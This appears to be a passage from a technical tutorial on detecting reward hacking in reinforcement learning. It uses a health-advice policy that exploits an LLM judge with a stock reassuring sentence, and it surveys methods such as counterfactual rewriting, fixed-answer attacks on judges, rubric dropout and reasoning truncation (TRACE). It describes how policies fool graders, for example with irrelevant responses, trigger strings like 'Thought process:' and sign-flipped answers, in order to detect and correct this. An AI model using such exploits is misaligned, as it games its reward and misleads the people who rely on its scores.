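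For the health policy, the training judge's average score rises from 0.72 at step 250 to 0.80 at step 400, while a panel's average score falls from 0.63 to 0.62. The policy is probably exploiting something, but the sentence of reassurance could still be harmless convergence.

### Remove the phrase and score the answer again

The developer next deletes the sentence from some answers, adds it to others, and compares each answer's scores with and without it. Comparing answers that already contain the sentence with answers that don't would be misleading, because they may differ in other ways. OpenAI's audit of creature words had this limitation.

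A reassuring tone throughout an answer is harder to remove than a fixed opening sentence, which can simply be deleted. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite the answer, changing only the feature of interest. Because such rewrites often change other things too, such as typos, *RATE* rewrites the answer twice, once to remove the feature and once to restore it, and compares the two rewrites with each other.

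Suppose a reassuring answer with several typos scores 6.0. A rewrite in a neutral tone also corrects the typos and scores 6.2, and a second rewrite that restores the reassurance scores 6.7. Comparing the original with the neutral rewrite suggests that reassurance lowers the score by 0.2. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect, an increase of 0.5.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. The second assumption can fail for an exploit. For example, if a reassuring opening makes a judge overlook a missing safety warning, removing the opening from sound answers would have little or no effect on the score.

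*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test that scored answers with and without a suspected keyword, "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote one response that contained the word and a similar one that didn't. The reward model under test gave the responses with the word an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it preferred the version with the word 76.9% of the time. Because the paired responses were only similar, their content might explain part of the difference. But four outside reward models gave the responses with "AI" lower scores on average, which suggests that the preference was peculiar to the first model.

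A change in score shows that the grader rewards the phrase, but not whether the phrase deserves it. To judge that, the developer should show people the same pairs without telling them which version the grader preferred. Some bias is likely in any case, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, along with preferences for the styles of particular models.

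Stronger judges don't remove the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges by adding fixed, harmless padding to answers, much like the sentence of reassurance. The measured bias was 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for one of the strongest.

For the health policy, deleting the sentence lowers the training judge's score by 0.08 and the panel's by 0.05. Human readers compare both versions of 300 answers and choose the one with the sentence 51% of the time. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so readers may have a slight preference, but there is no sign of a strong one. The judge and the panel therefore both seem to overvalue the sentence.

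The developer can now correct the earlier comparison by subtracting what the sentence added to the panel's average, which was about 0.02 at step 250, when 40% of answers had it, and 0.05 at step 400. The corrected score falls from 0.61 to 0.57, a clearer decline than the original figures showed. The spread of the sentence also accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.08 rise in the training judge's score. The remaining 0.03 or so must have another source, possibly a second exploit.

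This test requires a suspected phrase, and when none stands out, *RewardExplainer* (2026) offers a way to look for one. It used 50 pairs of scored responses to generate explanations of what a reward model preferred, then filtered them with edited responses and arrived at six possible biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a policy's outputs during training.

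### Paste the same answer under unrelated prompts

A developer can test the grader by submitting an answer to one question as the answer to another. If it scores well, the grader is rewarding something that has little to do with the question. The developer can submit the whole answer or only the suspected phrase, and should also score an empty answer for comparison.

The best-known demonstration is now mainly of historical interest. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant response to every question in three benchmarks judged by a GPT-4 model. The response achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

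The researchers had designed that response to confuse the judge. When they tried ordinary persuasive text, such as a claim that the answer met every criterion, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was below 1%. A developer who tested only such text would have wrongly cleared the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that later judges failed on much simpler strings, such as "Thought process:". A high score for a fixed answer is strong evidence of a flaw, but a low score shows only that this particular answer doesn't work.

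The developer should replace the question with another real one, because deleting it tests something different. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that cutting the question short barely changed reward models' scores for a solution, while shuffling the question or changing its numbers had a large effect. The scores seem to depend more on whether a solution is consistent than on whether it answers the question. A policy in training never sees a blank question, so a high score with the question deleted may not correspond to anything the policy could exploit.

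A fixed answer can also pass because it is correct. On τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, the grader checks the final state of a database and sometimes looks for required text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that 5 of the 115 retail tasks accept an empty record because they require no database change or output. The same grader correctly rejected a successful record after the researchers corrupted one of its database changes.

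For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should leave the database unchanged and tell the customer why it can't give a refund. The grader is therefore wrong to pass a silent agent only if the explanation is part of the task.

In the health example, an empty answer scores 0, and the sentence of reassurance scores 0.08 on its own. It also scores 0.08 when paired with the question "How many milligrams are in a gram?", where the judge wrongly credits it for acknowledging a concern the reader never expressed. A full answer about insomnia scores only 0.15 when paired with a question about a sprained ankle, so most of the judge's score depends on the question. The sentence gets a small, fixed bonus, which this policy receives on every prompt.

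### Change the reward and train again

Rescoring shows what the grader rewards now, but not whether that reward caused the formulaic outputs. To test this, the developer can correct the suspected flaw and repeat the training.

The second run should start from the original policy, because by step 400 every rollout contains the sentence and GRPO has no rollouts without it to reinforce. The correction should also target the suspected cause. For reward hacking that shows up as repetition, Verma recommends a stronger KL penalty and a repetition penalty. These may fix the text, but they are poor tests because they would suppress a repeated phrase whatever its cause.

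Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested, is a more general change because it removes criteria at random and doesn't require a specific suspicion. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. If the sentence of reassurance satisfies one criterion and the developer drops half of the criteria, the sentence earns reward on only about half of the steps.

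Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If the sentence satisfies both "acknowledges the reader's concern" and "uses a supportive tone", dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both on only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which would remove both on about half of steps. This raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points over independent dropout in six comparisons.

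Those gains may be partly due to chance. For one model on medical questions, the researchers ran each method twice. The two runs with independent dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference larger than any of the six gains. The reported 2.8-point gain for that model was measured against the lower score. The other comparisons used one run per condition. The 7-point benefit of ordinary dropout on science questions is larger than this variation, but a developer who retrains only once could easily misread a small change.

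Dropout is also a weak test for a single phrase. The researchers calculated that it only rescales each response's average advantage, and makes the advantage noisier when it depends on one criterion. A phrase that survives dropout could therefore still be an exploit.

For the health policy, it is better to rewrite the criterion so the judge gives credit only if the reader has expressed a worry and the answer responds to it specifically. With a learned reward model, the developer could instead insert the suspected feature into the worse answer of each pair and fine-tune the reward model on the results, as *RewardExplainer* did.

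If the sentence still comes to appear in most outputs after the reward is corrected, the cause is probably something else, perhaps another criterion, the fine-tuning data or the algorithm. A training run with random rewards can help distinguish these causes. If the sentence disappears and the gold score falls, the sentence, or something that came with it, was probably useful. If the gold score instead holds or improves, the old reward was probably favoring a sentence that added nothing useful.

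The developer does three training runs with each criterion, old and new. With the old one, the sentence comes to appear in most answers in every run. With the new one, it stays below 10% of answers, and the panel's score, corrected for its own bias, is at least as high as with the old one in every run. Together with the undeserved credit under the question about milligrams, this is good evidence that the policy was exploiting the judge. The exploit was minor, since it accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.80 score and most of each answer still addressed the question.

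### Cut the reasoning short

Another test, for policies that write out their reasoning before they answer, is to check whether the policy can earn the reward after only a small part of that reasoning. If it can, it may not need the rest. This test is based on the assumption that an exploit usually takes less work than the task.

TRACE, a test from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), cuts off a policy's reasoning at several points, forces it to answer each time and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. For example, an honest solution might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning, for an area of 0.25. A policy that has found the answer hidden in the prompt might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for an area of 0.975.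 TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, the verifier for mathematics problems accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Policies learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The minus sign is a formulaic output, but most measures of variety would miss it because it is so small. A language model that read the reasoning also often missed the exploit, because the reasoning looked sound. TRACE detected it because the policy already gave negative answers when forced to stop early.

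In another experiment, the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of exploits caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. TRACE scored close to 1, while the model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks with a solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model scored less than 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the policy was exploiting the reward, so neither could replace the test.

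TRACE can raise false alarms when a policy doesn't need all its reasoning but isn't exploiting a loophole. The policy may be able to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or it may keep writing after it has solved an easy problem. The researchers suggest checking for this extra writing on questions that have no loophole. The test can also miss exploits that the original policy already used, since they raise the threshold. It can't be used on a policy that has stopped writing reasoning, as one of the researchers' smaller models did.

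The test would add little in the health example, because a policy can write a decent answer about insomnia without reasoning first and would keep most of its reward after the cut, both before and after training. It would be more useful for a policy that solved mathematics problems using the same template every time. The template would probably be a harmless layout if the policy still needed its reasoning to reach the answer, but a policy that earned the reward from the first line would deserve a closer look.

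Policies may learn to exploit the test if a developer adds it to the reward to penalise answering too early. *CRoS* (2026) examined rewards based on a similar measurement, how much the final answer changes when part of the reasoning is removed. Models trained on these rewards wrote shorter reasoning with less useful information, and often didn't derive the answer explicitly. Removing part of the reasoning then changed their answers more, even though they reasoned no better.
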